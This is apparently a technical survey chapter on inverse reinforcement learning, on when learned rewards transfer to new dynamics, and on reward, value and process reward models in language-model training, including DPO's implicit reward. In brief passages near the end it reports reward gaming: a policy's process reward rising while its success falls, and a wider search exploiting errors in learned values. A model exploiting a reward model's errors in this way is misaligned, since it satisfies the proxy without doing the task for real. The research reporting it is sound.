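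AIRL did worse in their other experiments, even though the dynamics did not change. They reimplemented it with SAC and tuned it extensively, but it earned at most 1% of the expert's reward on three of four simulated robots and 19% on the fourth. New policies trained from scratch on f-IRL's rewards in the original environments earned between 82% and 102% of the expert's reward.

Luo and colleagues consider the state-only assumption too strict and instead try to remove the dynamics from a state-action reward. Their method, DARL, compresses the state and the action separately into two short codes, which are the classifier's only inputs. Another network predicts the next state from the codes, and training penalises codes that make this prediction easy. If the next state can't be inferred from the codes, the classifier can't use it to build a shaping term. To keep the reward informative about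 poor behaviour, DARL also saves the classifier every 5 rounds and averages the rewards from all the saved versions.

Luo and colleagues tested the rewards on four simulated robots under different strengths of gravity. They trained a policy on each learned reward and counted how often that reward and the true reward agreed on whether an update had improved the policy. Guessing would give an agreement rate of about 0.5.

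| Robot | DARL | AIRL, state-only | AIRL, state-action | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Hopper | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Walker2d | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.60 |

AIRL's state-only reward was close to useless in these tests, while agents trained on DARL's reward did about as well as agents trained on the true one and learned faster, which may mean that some shaping remained in DARL's reward. But when the joints' damping changed along with gravity, an ant trained on DARL's reward did much worse than one that kept GAIL's old policy with no further training. The penalty on predictable codes also needs careful tuning, because too large a penalty removes useful information. Luo and colleagues set it more than 3,000 times higher for the ant than for two of the other robots.

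*oIRL* (2020) reports poor results for AIRL on ants with altered legs and in new mazes, but the paper's experiments transferred the learned policies rather than the rewards, so the results are weak evidence about AIRL's rewards.

### Disagreement about why transfer fails

Zhang and Zhou attribute poor transfer to the algorithm that trains the policy inside AIRL. They compared SAC with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which learns only from data collected by the current policy. AIRL with SAC copied the expert faster and better, but its reward transferred poorly. AIRL with PPO produced rewards that transferred to new mazes, to the disabled ant and to an ant with legs twice as long. Training new policies on these rewards with SAC gave results close to those with the true reward.

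This is a useful warning that good imitation doesn't imply a good reward. It would also explain Arnob's failure with the ant. But the comparison was uneven because the PPO version trained on more than three times as many samples. Luo and colleagues also trained AIRL with PPO and still got poor rewards. Their g was a neural network with three hidden layers, which could have fitted far more functions than the linear g of Fu and colleagues.

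The theoretical explanation is also unsettled. Zhang and Zhou first argued that SAC's entropy bonus depends on the policy, and therefore on the dynamics, so the learned reward has to compensate for it. Their proof assumes an expert without an entropy bonus, but they trained the experts in their experiments with SAC. Later in 2024, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou attributed the problem to the higher variance of updates that reuse old data (*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

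The later paper also argues that AIRL itself is not at fault, because the rank condition almost always holds in large environments. If the transition probabilities are drawn at random, P − I has exactly one singular value of zero, and the others are close to 1. Zhang and colleagues extend this result to environments with a limited number of obstacles. But the road network shows that the rank condition doesn't guarantee the right reward. The random model also describes mazes poorly, since in its basic version every state can lead to every other in a single step.

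### Effort, fuel and other costs of actions

A state-only reward can't represent a preference between two actions that lead to the same state. Suppose the driver can take any road gently or fast, and driving fast burns extra fuel worth 1 but leads to the same next town. A soft expert who cares about fuel drives gently 73% of the time. Under a state-only reward, both ways of driving have the same Q, so the predicted share is 50% for any g and h. Firms' entry costs and farmers' replanting costs in the economic studies are also costs of actions.

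A learner restricted to a state-only reward cannot penalise effort directly, so it may instead penalise states that the expert avoids to save effort, such as a hilly town where driving uses more fuel. Like the penalty on ice, this penalty may be wrong for a different car.

Fu and colleagues measured the cost of the restriction in the training environments, where nothing had to transfer:

| | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | HalfCheetah |
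|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1,358.7 | 140.2 | 1,642.8 |
| AIRL, state-action | −204.7 | 1,238.6 | 139.1 | 1,839.8 |
| AIRL, state-only | −221.5 | 1,089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| Expert | −179.6 | 1,537.9 | 141.1 | 1,811.2 |

Restricting the learned reward to states made little difference to the swimmer but halved the HalfCheetah's score. The usual rewards for these robots penalize large motor commands, which a state-only reward can't do, but that penalty is probably too small to explain the whole drop. Arnob found that a state-only reward gave the best imitation with SAC, but compared the alternatives in only one environment with a single random seed.

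A designer can sometimes avoid the restriction by adding information to the state. If the state records how much extra fuel the last step burned, a reward of −1.11 per recorded unit has the same effect as a penalty of 1 per unit when the fuel is burned. When waiting is allowed, all the enlarged states are still linked, so the learner can recover this reward up to a constant.

The state should not record which road the driver took last. If it did, "in B, having come from A" and "in B, having waited" would be different states, and no state would lead to both. The states would no longer all be linked, and the learned reward could again contain values from the old map.

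## Learning one reward from demonstrations in several environments

A learner can also narrow down the reward by watching an expert in more than one environment, without having to assume that actions carry no penalty. Cao and colleagues explain that new dynamics change the later consequences of an action but not its immediate reward, so the learner can begin to separate the two by comparing the expert's choices before and after the change.

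### What two environments leave undetermined

Demonstrations leave a subspace of rewards undetermined, and this subspace depends on the dynamics, so it usually differs between environments. A reward that explains a soft expert in two environments can differ from the true reward only by a vector in both subspaces. Constant vectors are always in both, so at best the learner can determine the reward up to a constant.

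The formula of Cao and colleagues from an earlier section leads to a test for this. Let π₀ and v₀ be the expert's policy and soft values under dynamics P₀, and π₁ and v₁ those under P₁. The reward is the same in both environments, so

log π₀ + (E − γP₀)v₀ = log π₁ + (E − γP₁)v₁

The learner knows the policies and the dynamics, which leaves v₀ and v₁ unknown. With N states and M actions, this is a system of N × M linear equations in 2N unknowns. The solution is unique up to a constant exactly when

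rank [ E − γP₀, E − γP₁ ] = 2|S| − 1

where |S| is the number of states and the brackets place the two matrices side by side. Cao and colleagues had stated an equivalent condition that is harder to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues derived the rank condition in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and proved that it is both necessary and sufficient.

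We can apply the test to the version of the road network in which the driver can wait in any town and earns 1.11 for each step spent at G. The reward then has ten entries, one for each road and one for waiting in each town. Watching an expert on the original map leaves five numbers undetermined. If the learner also watches an expert on the map where the road out of B leads back to A, this removes only one of the five unknowns, because everything except that road works as before. The rank is 6, and the test requires 9.

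A second expert who drives on the original map with a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9 is much more informative. The rank is then 9, so the learner can determine the whole reward up to a constant. The less patient driver gives less weight to later rewards, so the learner can compare the two drivers' choices to work out how much of each action's value comes later. Rolland and colleagues prove that two experts with different discount factors are enough to determine a reward for states and actions whenever the dynamics would let the learner determine a state-only reward from one expert.

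The rank condition seems easy to satisfy when the dynamics vary everywhere. Rolland and colleagues tested 100 randomly generated pairs of problems with 18 states and 5 actions, and the condition held for every pair. It also held for two versions of a 100-cell grid that differed only in whether 20% or 40% of moves went in a random direction.

### Transfer without a fully determined reward

Some rewards cannot be determined no matter how many environments the learner observes. Suppose the weather is part of the state and the driver enjoys sunshine. The driver's choice of road does not affect the weather, so the learner cannot infer this preference from the roads the driver chooses. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never fully identifiable if the state includes an exogenous variable like this, which changes independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state. Economic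 models often include one, such as the state of the stock market.

This kind of ambiguity is harmless, because the driver can't affect the weather on a new map either. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a weaker condition for transfer to a particular new environment. Every reward that fits the two observed experts gives an optimal policy in the new environment if and only if observing a third expert there would rule out none of those rewards. In terms of subspaces, every vector that both old environments leave undetermined must also be undetermined in the new one.

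This was tested on a grid where wind pushes the agent and the wind's direction is part of the state. After four experts demonstrated under different wind patterns, further experts added no information. The recovered reward still differed from the true one, but it gave an optimal policy under a new wind pattern.

In another test, a firm chose how much to invest while its productivity fluctuated. The model had 400 states, and the rank was 552, below the required 799. A reward learned at volatilities of 0.02 and 0.04 still correctly predicted the firm's behaviour when volatility was 0.6. When Rolland and colleagues also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features (sales, remaining capital and investment), they could recover the weights exactly.

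### One task after another

A learner that keeps working for the same person will see that person's preferences in many tasks. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split the reward in each task into a known part specific to that task, such as a reward for parking a car, and an unknown part θ that is the same in every task, such as a reward for courtesy towards pedestrians and other drivers. They assume that θ depends only on the state and that the person acts strictly optimally for the sum of the two parts.

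If the agent can choose the tasks, it can find θ by binary search. It gives the person a choice between staying in a state s forever and moving to a reference state whose total reward is zero. If the person stays, then θ(s) plus the task's reward for s is at least zero. The agent then changes the task's reward and watches again, halving the range of possible values for θ(s) each time. It can do this for all states at once, so the number of demonstrations doesn't depend on the number of states. If θ lies between −1 and 1 everywhere, seven demonstrations are enough to find every entry of θ to within 0.01.

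The agent usually can't choose its tasks this freely. In a second version, tasks arrive in any order, and the agent proposes a policy for each. The person demonstrates the right behaviour only if the proposal falls short by more than ε. The agent keeps track of an ellipsoid that contains every θ still possible, and plans as if θ were at its centre. Each mistake rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the agent draws a new, smaller one around the rest. Amin and colleagues prove that it makes at most

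2d(d + 1) · log( 4√d / ε )

mistakes, where d is the number of unknown entries in θ. With five towns, one of them serving as the reference, d is 4. The agent can then make up to 267 mistakes when ε is 0.01. They also prove that in the worst case any algorithm makes a number of mistakes that grows at least in proportion to d · log(1/ε).

The agent may never learn θ this way. If the same task keeps coming back, one demonstration is enough for the agent to perform it well, and it learns nothing new from later rounds. The bound limits mistakes in the tasks that arrive, which is often what the person cares about.

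### Two environments that differ too little

The rank condition assumes that the learner knows the experts' policies exactly. With a limited number of demonstrations, the learner can only estimate them, and small errors in the estimates can cause large errors in the reward if the two environments are nearly alike. Cao and colleagues warned about this in 2021, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour constructed an extreme example in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

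The example has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions. The expert gets a reward of 1 for each step in state 1 and no reward in state 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. In the first environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. Since the actions make no difference, a soft expert chooses between them at random. In the second environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.25, except when the agent takes action 0 in state 0, which raises the probability to 0.25 + β, where β is small.

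The rank condition holds for any β above zero, but when β is small, the learner can need many observations to rule out a wrong reward. Suppose it recovers the true reward with its sign reversed, so that state 1 now has a penalty of 1. This reward fits the first expert's choices perfectly, because it also makes both actions equally good in the first environment. In the second environment with β = 0.01, the true expert takes action 0 in state 0 about 49.8% of the time, and an expert with the reversed reward would take it about 50.2% of the time. The learner would need to see about 50,000 choices in that state before the difference reached two standard errors.

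Now suppose that under new dynamics the agent can never leave state 1, and in state 0 it can either stay or move to state 1. The true expert stays in state 0 only 21% of the time, whereas an agent with the reversed reward stays 96% of the time. Starting from state 0, the agent's expected total, including the entropy bonus, is 5.85 instead of 15.48. It loses nothing if it starts in state 1, so the average loss is 4.81. (The formula printed in the paper puts the choice in state 1 instead, which would make the loss only about 1.1, but the paper's figure of 4.81 matches the dynamics described here.)

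### Angles between environments

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank condition with a measure of how much the two undetermined subspaces differ. Two lines through the same point form one angle, while larger subspaces form several, called principal angles. The first principal angle, θ₁, is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one subspace and a unit vector in the other. The second, θ₂, is the smallest angle between two such vectors that are perpendicular to those already chosen, and so on.

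For two environments with the same discount factor, θ₁ is always zero, because both subspaces contain the constant vectors. The rank condition holds exactly when θ₂ is above zero. In the two-state example with β = 0.01, θ₂ is only about 0.36 degrees.

Suppose each expert's policy is within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that an agent which plans with this reward under any dynamics at all then loses at most

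ε̂ / ( ησ · sin²(θ₂/2) )

of the true reward. Here η and σ are constants that depend on the entropy bonus, the discount factor and the range of possible rewards. We can picture the proof in two dimensions. Each expert confines the learned reward to a narrow band around a line through the true reward. If the lines cross at a right angle, the bands overlap only in a small square. If they are nearly parallel, the overlap is a long, thin diamond, and the learned reward may lie at its far end. With θ₂ at 90 degrees the sine term multiplies ε̂ by 2, but at 0.36 degrees it multiplies ε̂ by about 100,000.

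The bound is useful for comparing pairs of environments, but it is far too loose to predict an actual loss. For the usual entropy bonus, the constants include the factor exp(2R/(1 − γ)), where R is the size of the largest reward relative to the strength of the bonus. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, this factor alone is about 485 million. Replacing the usual entropy with the Tsallis entropy, another measure of randomness, avoids the exponential. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and leave open whether they can be improved.

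A second theorem covers a reward learned from a single expert. It limits the loss under new dynamics to

(2/η) · the larger of 2ε̂/σ and D² · sin²(θmax)

where D is the largest distance between two candidate rewards and θmax is the largest principal angle between the old and new environments. More demonstrations reduce ε̂ but not the term with θmax, which is small only if the dynamics have changed little. So a learner with two environments wants them to be very different from each other, while a learner with one needs the new environment to be similar to it.

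Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's algorithm plans with the current reward in every environment. In each one, it compares how often the resulting policy and that environment's expert take each action in each state, then adjusts the reward using the sum of these differences across environments. With K environments, each adjustment requires solving K planning problems, and the number of adjustments in their guarantee grows with K². Learning a more transferable reward therefore requires considerably more planning during training.

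The algorithm was tested on a grid with wind from the north for one expert and from the east for the other. The wind pushed the agent an extra cell with a probability between 0.01 and 1, and each expert gave between 1,000 and a million demonstrations. Stronger wind increased θ₂, brought the learned reward closer to the true one, and improved performance in two new environments, one with wind from the south and one with no wind but with the directions of the actions swapped.

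### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

A robotics laboratory can often change an object's weight easily, but it needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) therefore let the learner choose which dynamics from a fixed list to use for each new batch of demonstrations.

The learner needs to know how much each environment would reveal about the reward weights θ. Villin and colleagues measure this with the matrix of second derivatives of the optimal soft value with respect to θ. The matrix is large in directions where changing the weights slightly would noticeably change the expert's behaviour, and zero in directions that the environment leaves undetermined.

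As a simple case, suppose the only feature in the road network is "enters G", with a true weight of 10. If p is the probability of going through B, the information in one trip is p(1 − p) times the squared difference between the two routes' feature totals. The table shows how the information changes if someone adds towns to the route through C.

| Map | Trips through B | Information per trip |
|---|---|---|
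| Original | 71% | 0.0017 |
| One more town after C | 85% | 0.0038 |
| Two more towns after C | 92% | 0.0044 |
| C is a dead end | 99.99% | 0.0001 |

On the original map the two routes are so similar that the driver's choice depends little on the weight. If C is a dead end, the driver almost never goes there, whether the weight is 10 or 12. The map with two extra towns lies between these extremes, and the learner needs about 2.6 times as many trips on the original map as on this one to estimate the weight with the same precision.

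With several features, the learner also has to consider what it already knows. It adds up the information from past demonstrations and picks the environment that would reveal the most in directions where this total is still small. This calculation depends on the unknown weights, so the learner goes through the available environments in turn during a warm-up phase, then uses its current estimate of the weights.

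Villin and colleagues prove that, after n rounds with m demonstrations each, the largest loss in any environment on the list is of order

d⋆ · d_U / (n · m)

apart from logarithms. Here d_U is the number of independent directions in θ that the environments on the list can reveal together, and d⋆ is a related measure that also takes account of noise in the demonstrations. With the batch size fixed, the error falls in proportion to 1/n. The length of the list affects how long the warm-up takes, but not this rate. For dynamics outside the list there is an additional error, which depends on the directions that no environment on the list reveals. More demonstrations can't reduce this part.

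These results assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows the expert's temperature, which sets how strongly rewards influence the expert's choices. Without knowing the temperature, the learner couldn't distinguish a driver with a weight of 10 from a more erratic driver with a weight of 20. If the assumed temperature is wrong, the guarantees still hold, with an extra error term that reflects how far the expert is from optimal under the assumed model.

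In one experiment, the list consisted of 100 random mazes with 49 cells and three possible goals. A learner that chose mazes actively from the start did as well after 20 demonstrations as one that went through them in turn did after 100. The version with a warm-up, which is the one the theorem covers, needed about 60 demonstrations to catch up with the fully active learner. The active learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked all the goals. In these mazes the expert wandered at random, which revealed that the remaining cells all had the same reward.

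Another experiment used random problems with 20 states, 5 actions and a list of 10 environments. After 100 demonstrations, Villin and colleagues measured the largest loss over 1,000 environments that were not on the list. In the "even" lists, all pairs of environments differed about equally, while in the "uneven" lists some pairs were much more alike than others. The table gives the loss multiplied by 100.

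| Method | Even list | Uneven list |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Active choice made little difference on the even lists, where every environment was about equally useful. On the uneven lists, it reduced the loss by about a third compared with taking the environments in turn. The last two rows matter more for choosing between a reward and a policy. A reward learned in a single environment transferred worse than a copy of the expert's policy, even though the agent with the reward planned again for every new environment and the copy required no planning. The reward became clearly better only with demonstrations from several environments, and on the uneven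 lists these helped little unless the learner chose the environments well.

### The average of all compatible rewards

Sometimes the expert can demonstrate in only one environment, and no other information about the reward is available. Most methods then pick one of the rewards that fit the demonstrations. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) instead maximise performance under the least favourable reward that fits. Their algorithm applies this approach to deciding which of two policies a person would prefer.

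In a later paper, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) argue that planning for the worst case can be too conservative and hard to compute. They propose minimising the average loss over the compatible rewards instead. Since a policy's expected total reward is linear in the reward function, this is the same as planning with the average reward, or centroid.

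The average of the compatible rewards, or centroid, depends on how much weight each reward gets. Giving equal weight to all rewards with entries between −1 and 1 makes some expert policies more likely than others before the learner has seen any data. Lazzati and Metelli remove this bias by limiting the size of the values and advantages instead of the rewards. For a soft expert, every compatible reward equals log π(a | s) plus a shaping term computed from some value function v. For every v within the limits, −v is also within them, so the shaping terms cancel in the average and the centroid is log π(a | s). For a strictly optimal expert, the centroid is 1 for the expert's action in each visited state and 0 for the other actions there. A learner can estimate both centroids from demonstrations alone, without knowing the dynamics.

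However, log π is the soft advantage, which is a poor reward to transfer, as discussed in earlier sections. If the agent plans with this reward and the same entropy bonus as the expert, its soft values are zero everywhere under any dynamics, so it repeats the expert's old policy exactly. On the diverted map, this driver still turns towards B 71% of the time, while a soft driver with the true reward would do so only 21% of the time.

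Lazzati and Metelli plan without an entropy bonus, which can give a better result. Without the bonus, each lap between A and B adds another −0.34, for a discounted total of about −1.8, so the driver prefers the route through C, which totals −1.24. But if the reward for entering G were 20 instead of 10, the expert would choose B 86% of the time, and a driver who planned with the logarithms of the new probabilities would loop forever.

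In simulations on a 10 by 10 grid, Lazzati and Metelli reversed the directions of the four moves and sometimes made certain cells off limits. The resulting policies repeated the expert's recorded actions as far as possible. Averaging is therefore a reasonable way to extend imitation to an environment with new restrictions, but it can't supply the information about goals that a second environment would.

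### Learning the reward and the new values together

Even when the learner has enough information to settle on one reward, errors in its estimate affect the values it computes in the new environment. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) examines how to limit this effect. The learner has expert demonstrations from a source environment and transitions from a target environment, without rewards or an expert there. It removes the ambiguity in the reward by normalising it, as economists do.

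In the simplest case, one action a₀ has a reward of zero in every state. The learner estimates a function q₁ for the source environment from the expert's policy π, and then obtains the reward from it:

q₁(s, a) = log π(a | s) + γ · the average of q₁(s′, a₀) over next states s′

r(s, a) = q₁(s, a) − q₁(s, a₀)

The goal is to transfer a reward, but the learner represents it through something very like a value function. The term −q₁(s, a₀) is the expert's soft value of s in the source environment. Subtracting q₁(s, a₀) removes the long-run values from that environment, provided that the reward of a₀ is zero.

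The obvious procedure is to estimate q₁, compute r from it, and then solve the soft Bellman equation for the target's action values, q₂. If q₁ doesn't satisfy its own equation exactly, the resulting error in r passes directly into q₂. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for q₁ and q₂ as one problem.

To see why this helps, suppose q₁ is too high by a small amount Δ(s, a). The reward is then wrong by Δ(s, a) − Δ(s, a₀). The source equation also no longer balances, and because it is linear in q₁, the imbalance determines Δ. For small errors, solving the two equations together has the same effect as calculating Δ from this imbalance and subtracting the resulting reward error from the target equation. This removes the part of the error in q₂ that is proportional to Δ.

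The cancellation does not remove errors in the estimated dynamics of either environment. If the learner can solve the estimated source equation exactly, as it can in a small table, that step leaves no error to cancel and the joint method loses this advantage. Hao and colleagues also caution that the joint method is not guaranteed to do better in every sample, because it solves a larger problem.

The experiment compared the methods in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and 8 combinations of treatments, using "no treatment" as a₀. The target environment's clinical dynamics differed from the source's. The learner had 2,500 episodes from the source and 25,000 from the target, each 20 steps long. The table shows the mean squared error of the target's state values, and the regret, which is how much less reward the learned policy received than the best one. The policy is less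 random at lower temperatures.

| Target temperature | Value error, reward first | Value error, joint | Regret, reward first | Regret, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83.38 | 6.74 | 0.171 | 0.168 |
| 0.2 | 72.77 | 6.33 | 0.0595 | 0.0570 |
| 0.4 | 22.60 | 2.87 | 0.0554 | 0.0546 |

The joint method reduced the value error by a factor of 8 to 12, but the regret by only 1 to 4%. An agent that only has to act gains little from the more accurate values here, because its policy depends only on which action has the highest value. The improvement matters more to someone who needs to know how well a treatment policy will work before using it. The accuracy of the reward estimates was also a poor guide to performance. At a temperature of 0.05, a variant that started from the reward-first solution and learned a joint correction had almost four times the joint method's reward error, yet both had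 a regret of 0.168.

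## Rewards and values in language-model training

Developers of language models also choose between learning a reward function and learning a value function, but they mostly use comparisons instead of demonstrations. People read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), learns a reward function from these preferences and then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly on it.

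### Text as a decision problem

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes this as an MDP. The state is the prompt and the text written so far, an action is the next token, and each action adds that token to the end of the text to give the next state. The answer ends with a special token, and there is usually no discount.

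These dynamics are known, deterministic and the same for every model and prompt. A reward that contains long-run values from one set of dynamics does harm only if the dynamics change, so the main danger in the diverted road example does not arise here.

An exact search for the best answer is still infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ answers of 20 tokens. Developers therefore approximate planning by training the model with reinforcement learning, or by sampling several answers and keeping the one with the highest reward (best-of-N).

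The prompts, the model writing the answers and its tools can all change. A new prompt leads to states that no training answer reached, so any learned score has to generalise from similar text. A different model may continue the same partial answer differently, which changes the values but not the rewards. Tools make the dynamics uncertain again, because a search engine or a program adds text that the model didn't choose. If the search engine changes, the same query may lead to a different state, just as the road out of B led somewhere different after the roadworks.

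### Scores for finished and partial answers

A reward model takes a prompt and a finished answer and returns a number. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 as

σ( r₁ − r₂ ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

A reward difference of 1 between two answers corresponds to a 73% chance that the higher-reward answer is preferred. Only differences matter, so adding the same number to the rewards of all answers to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities.

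A value model scores a partial answer by predicting the reward that the language model will receive if it continues. A process reward model scores the steps in a chain of reasoning, and despite its name, the common kind is also a value function. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines its target as the probability that a particular policy reaches a correct final answer from the current step. Developers estimate this probability by having the policy finish the partial answer N times and recording the share of correct answers.

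Suppose a model can solve an equation by a shortcut or by a routine calculation. A correct shortcut earns a reward of 2, the routine solution earns 1, and a botched shortcut earns 0. These rewards are the same whichever model writes the answer, but the value of the first step depends on how well the model can finish. Suppose a strong model completes the shortcut correctly 88% of the time and a weak one 10%.

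| First step | Value if the strong model finishes | Value if the weak model finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Start the shortcut | 1.76 | 0.20 |
| Start the routine calculation | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the weak model follows the strong model's values, it tries the shortcut and earns 0.20 on average, although it could have earned 1. The dynamics haven't changed, but the values are wrong for the weak model because they depend on how the strong model would finish the answer.

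### Changing the model that finishes the answer

Qiao and colleagues split a process reward model's error into two parts. If q₁ is the success probability under the policy that supplied the training data, and q₂ is the probability under the policy that now uses the scores, then

score − q₂ = (score − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂)

Better training can reduce the first bracket. The second remains even if the process reward model has learned q₁ perfectly.

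They measured both kinds of error on maths problems with images. When the same policy supplied the training data and the test continuations, the process reward model's errors on familiar kinds of problem were centred on zero. When a weaker model with 2 billion parameters finished each partial answer 16 times, the process reward model overestimated the weaker model's chances of success, and did so more on an unfamiliar set of problems. The overestimate on the unfamiliar set probably combines both kinds of error, since new problems are harder to score as well as harder to solve.

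Qiao and colleagues correct for this by training several process reward models and giving more weight to those that give lower scores. This improved the estimates and the answers chosen with them. But lowering a score is a crude substitute for knowing what the weaker model can do. In the example, the correction would have to reverse the ranking of the two first steps.

A language model's policy changes during reinforcement learning as training improves it. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) reports that using a process reward model to choose among several responses raised success rates considerably for agents with earlier policies but only a little for those with later ones. The later policies may have had less room to improve. A clearer failure occurred when the process reward model had learned from only 10,000 attempts. As training continued, the process reward kept rising while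 the agent's success rate peaked and then fell. The paper suggests that the policy had drifted too far from the behaviour in the training data, or that there were too few attempts to learn from.

One way to keep value estimates current is to give the value model information about the policy, the model that writes the answer. According to *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), even GPT-5 predicts values poorly without enough information about the policy. The paper's value model reads a description of the policy and reasons in text before it gives an estimate. *V0* (2026) presents a value model that reads a list of past prompts and how well the policy did on them, then predicts how well the policy will do on a new prompt. When the policy improves, developers can update the list instead of retraining the value model. This method resembles the policy-dynamics value functions of Raileanu and colleagues,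 which took a description of the policy as an input. However, *V0* makes its prediction before the policy generates the first token, so it can't help the policy choose the next step partway through an answer.

A reward function for finished answers should transfer between language models more easily than a value function. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) improved a reward model using answers from a Llama model, then used it to train a Mistral model. The Mistral model scored up to 4.8 points higher on a test of instruction following than it did with the original reward model. The improvement therefore wasn't specific to Llama, although reward models can make mistakes on answers unlike those they learned from.

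Process rewards can transfer to new problems too. *rePIRL* (2026) learned a process reward model through inverse reinforcement learning and used it to train a policy on new maths datasets without any reward for correct final answers. The policy did about as well as one trained with rewards for correct answers. Transfer from maths to tool use seems harder. In *ToolPRMBench* (2026), many general-purpose process reward models averaged no more than 55% accuracy in judging steps that use tools, while models trained for tool use did substantially better. Maths and tool use differ in both their subject and the consequences of each step, so the result doesn't show which difference lowered accuracy.

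### The value function inside direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, uses neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement learning loop. It starts from a reference model π_ref and trains a language model π directly on the preferences. For each answer, it uses

β log( π(answer | prompt) / π_ref(answer | prompt) )

as the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula. This is called the implicit reward. It is positive for answers that π finds more probable than π_ref does, and β sets the penalty for departing from the reference.

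The original derivation treats the whole answer as one action. Rafailov and colleagues derive the same method one token at a time. RLHF maximises the reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model, so the soft Bellman equations become

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

V(s) = β log Σ π_ref(a | s) exp( Q(s, a) / β ), summed over all tokens a

π(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β )

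(Rafailov and colleagues include the reference term in Q instead, which changes the bookkeeping but not the result.) Taking the logarithm of the last line and substituting the first gives

β log( π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ) = Q(s, a) − V(s) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

In DPO, the implicit reward of a token is its advantage, which equals the true reward plus potential-based shaping with the value function V as the potential. Over a whole answer, the implicit rewards add up to the total true reward minus V(prompt). Two answers to the same prompt share the V(prompt) term, so it cancels when they are compared, and DPO can therefore explain the same preferences as an ordinary reward model.

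We can check this with the equation-solving example. If β is 1 and the reference model chooses each method half the time and completes half its shortcuts correctly, the soft values are 1.24 for the prompt, 1.43 after starting the shortcut and 1 after starting the routine calculation.

| Answer | True reward | Implicit reward of the first step | Implicit reward of the rest | Total implicit reward |
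|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct shortcut | 2 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Routine calculation | 1 | −0.24 | 0 | −0.24 |
| Botched shortcut | 0 | 0.19 | −1.43 | −1.24 |

Each total is the true reward minus 1.24, so it ranks finished answers correctly whichever model wrote them. The scores for the first step, however, depend on which model finishes the answer. They favour the shortcut because the trained model completes it correctly 88% of the time. They would mislead the weak model, just as the strong model's values did. DPO's implicit reward therefore works like a reward for whole answers and like a value function for partial ones.

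Rafailov and colleagues looked for this behaviour in a model with 2.8 billion parameters that summarised Reddit posts. In one summary of a job interview, they changed the salary offer from $38,000 to $250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. The implicit rewards changed mainly at the incorrect tokens, even though training had only compared whole summaries. Rafailov and colleagues describe this evidence as qualitative.

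The same paper also tests whether the model's probabilities can guide a search. Beam search keeps several promising partial answers and extends each of them. By the equation above, searching for high reward plus the value of the last state is the same as searching for high probability under an ideal DPO model. Keeping five partial answers raised the win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10 to 15%. Wider searches produced much longer summaries and lower win rates, which suggests that the search was exploiting errors in the learned values.

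More reinforcement learning with the trained model's implicit reward would not necessarily help. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) explains that the model is already the optimal policy for that reward.

### Recovering a reward from an ordinary language model

Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the one-to-one match between Q-functions and rewards in IQ-Learn also holds for text. A language model's logits, the scores from which it computes next-token probabilities, can serve as Q. The inverse Bellman step, which subtracts the value of the next state from Q, then gives a reward even for a model that has not been trained on preference data.

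According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), Li and colleagues proved in 2025 that these logits are the optimal Q-function for a particular inverse reinforcement learning problem. They assumed that the training text consists of nearly optimal demonstrations, and called the recovered reward endogenous. This gives developers a reward without collecting preferences, but its information still comes from the demonstrations. Without a discount, the recovered rewards for an answer add up to

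V(prompt) + log π(answer | prompt)

Of two answers to the same prompt, the more probable one therefore has the higher reward. If the training text contains a common mistake, the model may give that mistake a high probability and so a high reward. The rewards of individual tokens are also partly arbitrary, because behaviour alone doesn't determine Q.

*B-Coder* (2023) applies an inverse Bellman step to a Q-function from reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The recovered reward helps choose among candidate programs, which is useful when a user describes a program but provides no tests. Because the Q-function learned from the results of running programs as well as from examples of code, the recovered reward can contain more information than imitation alone would provide.

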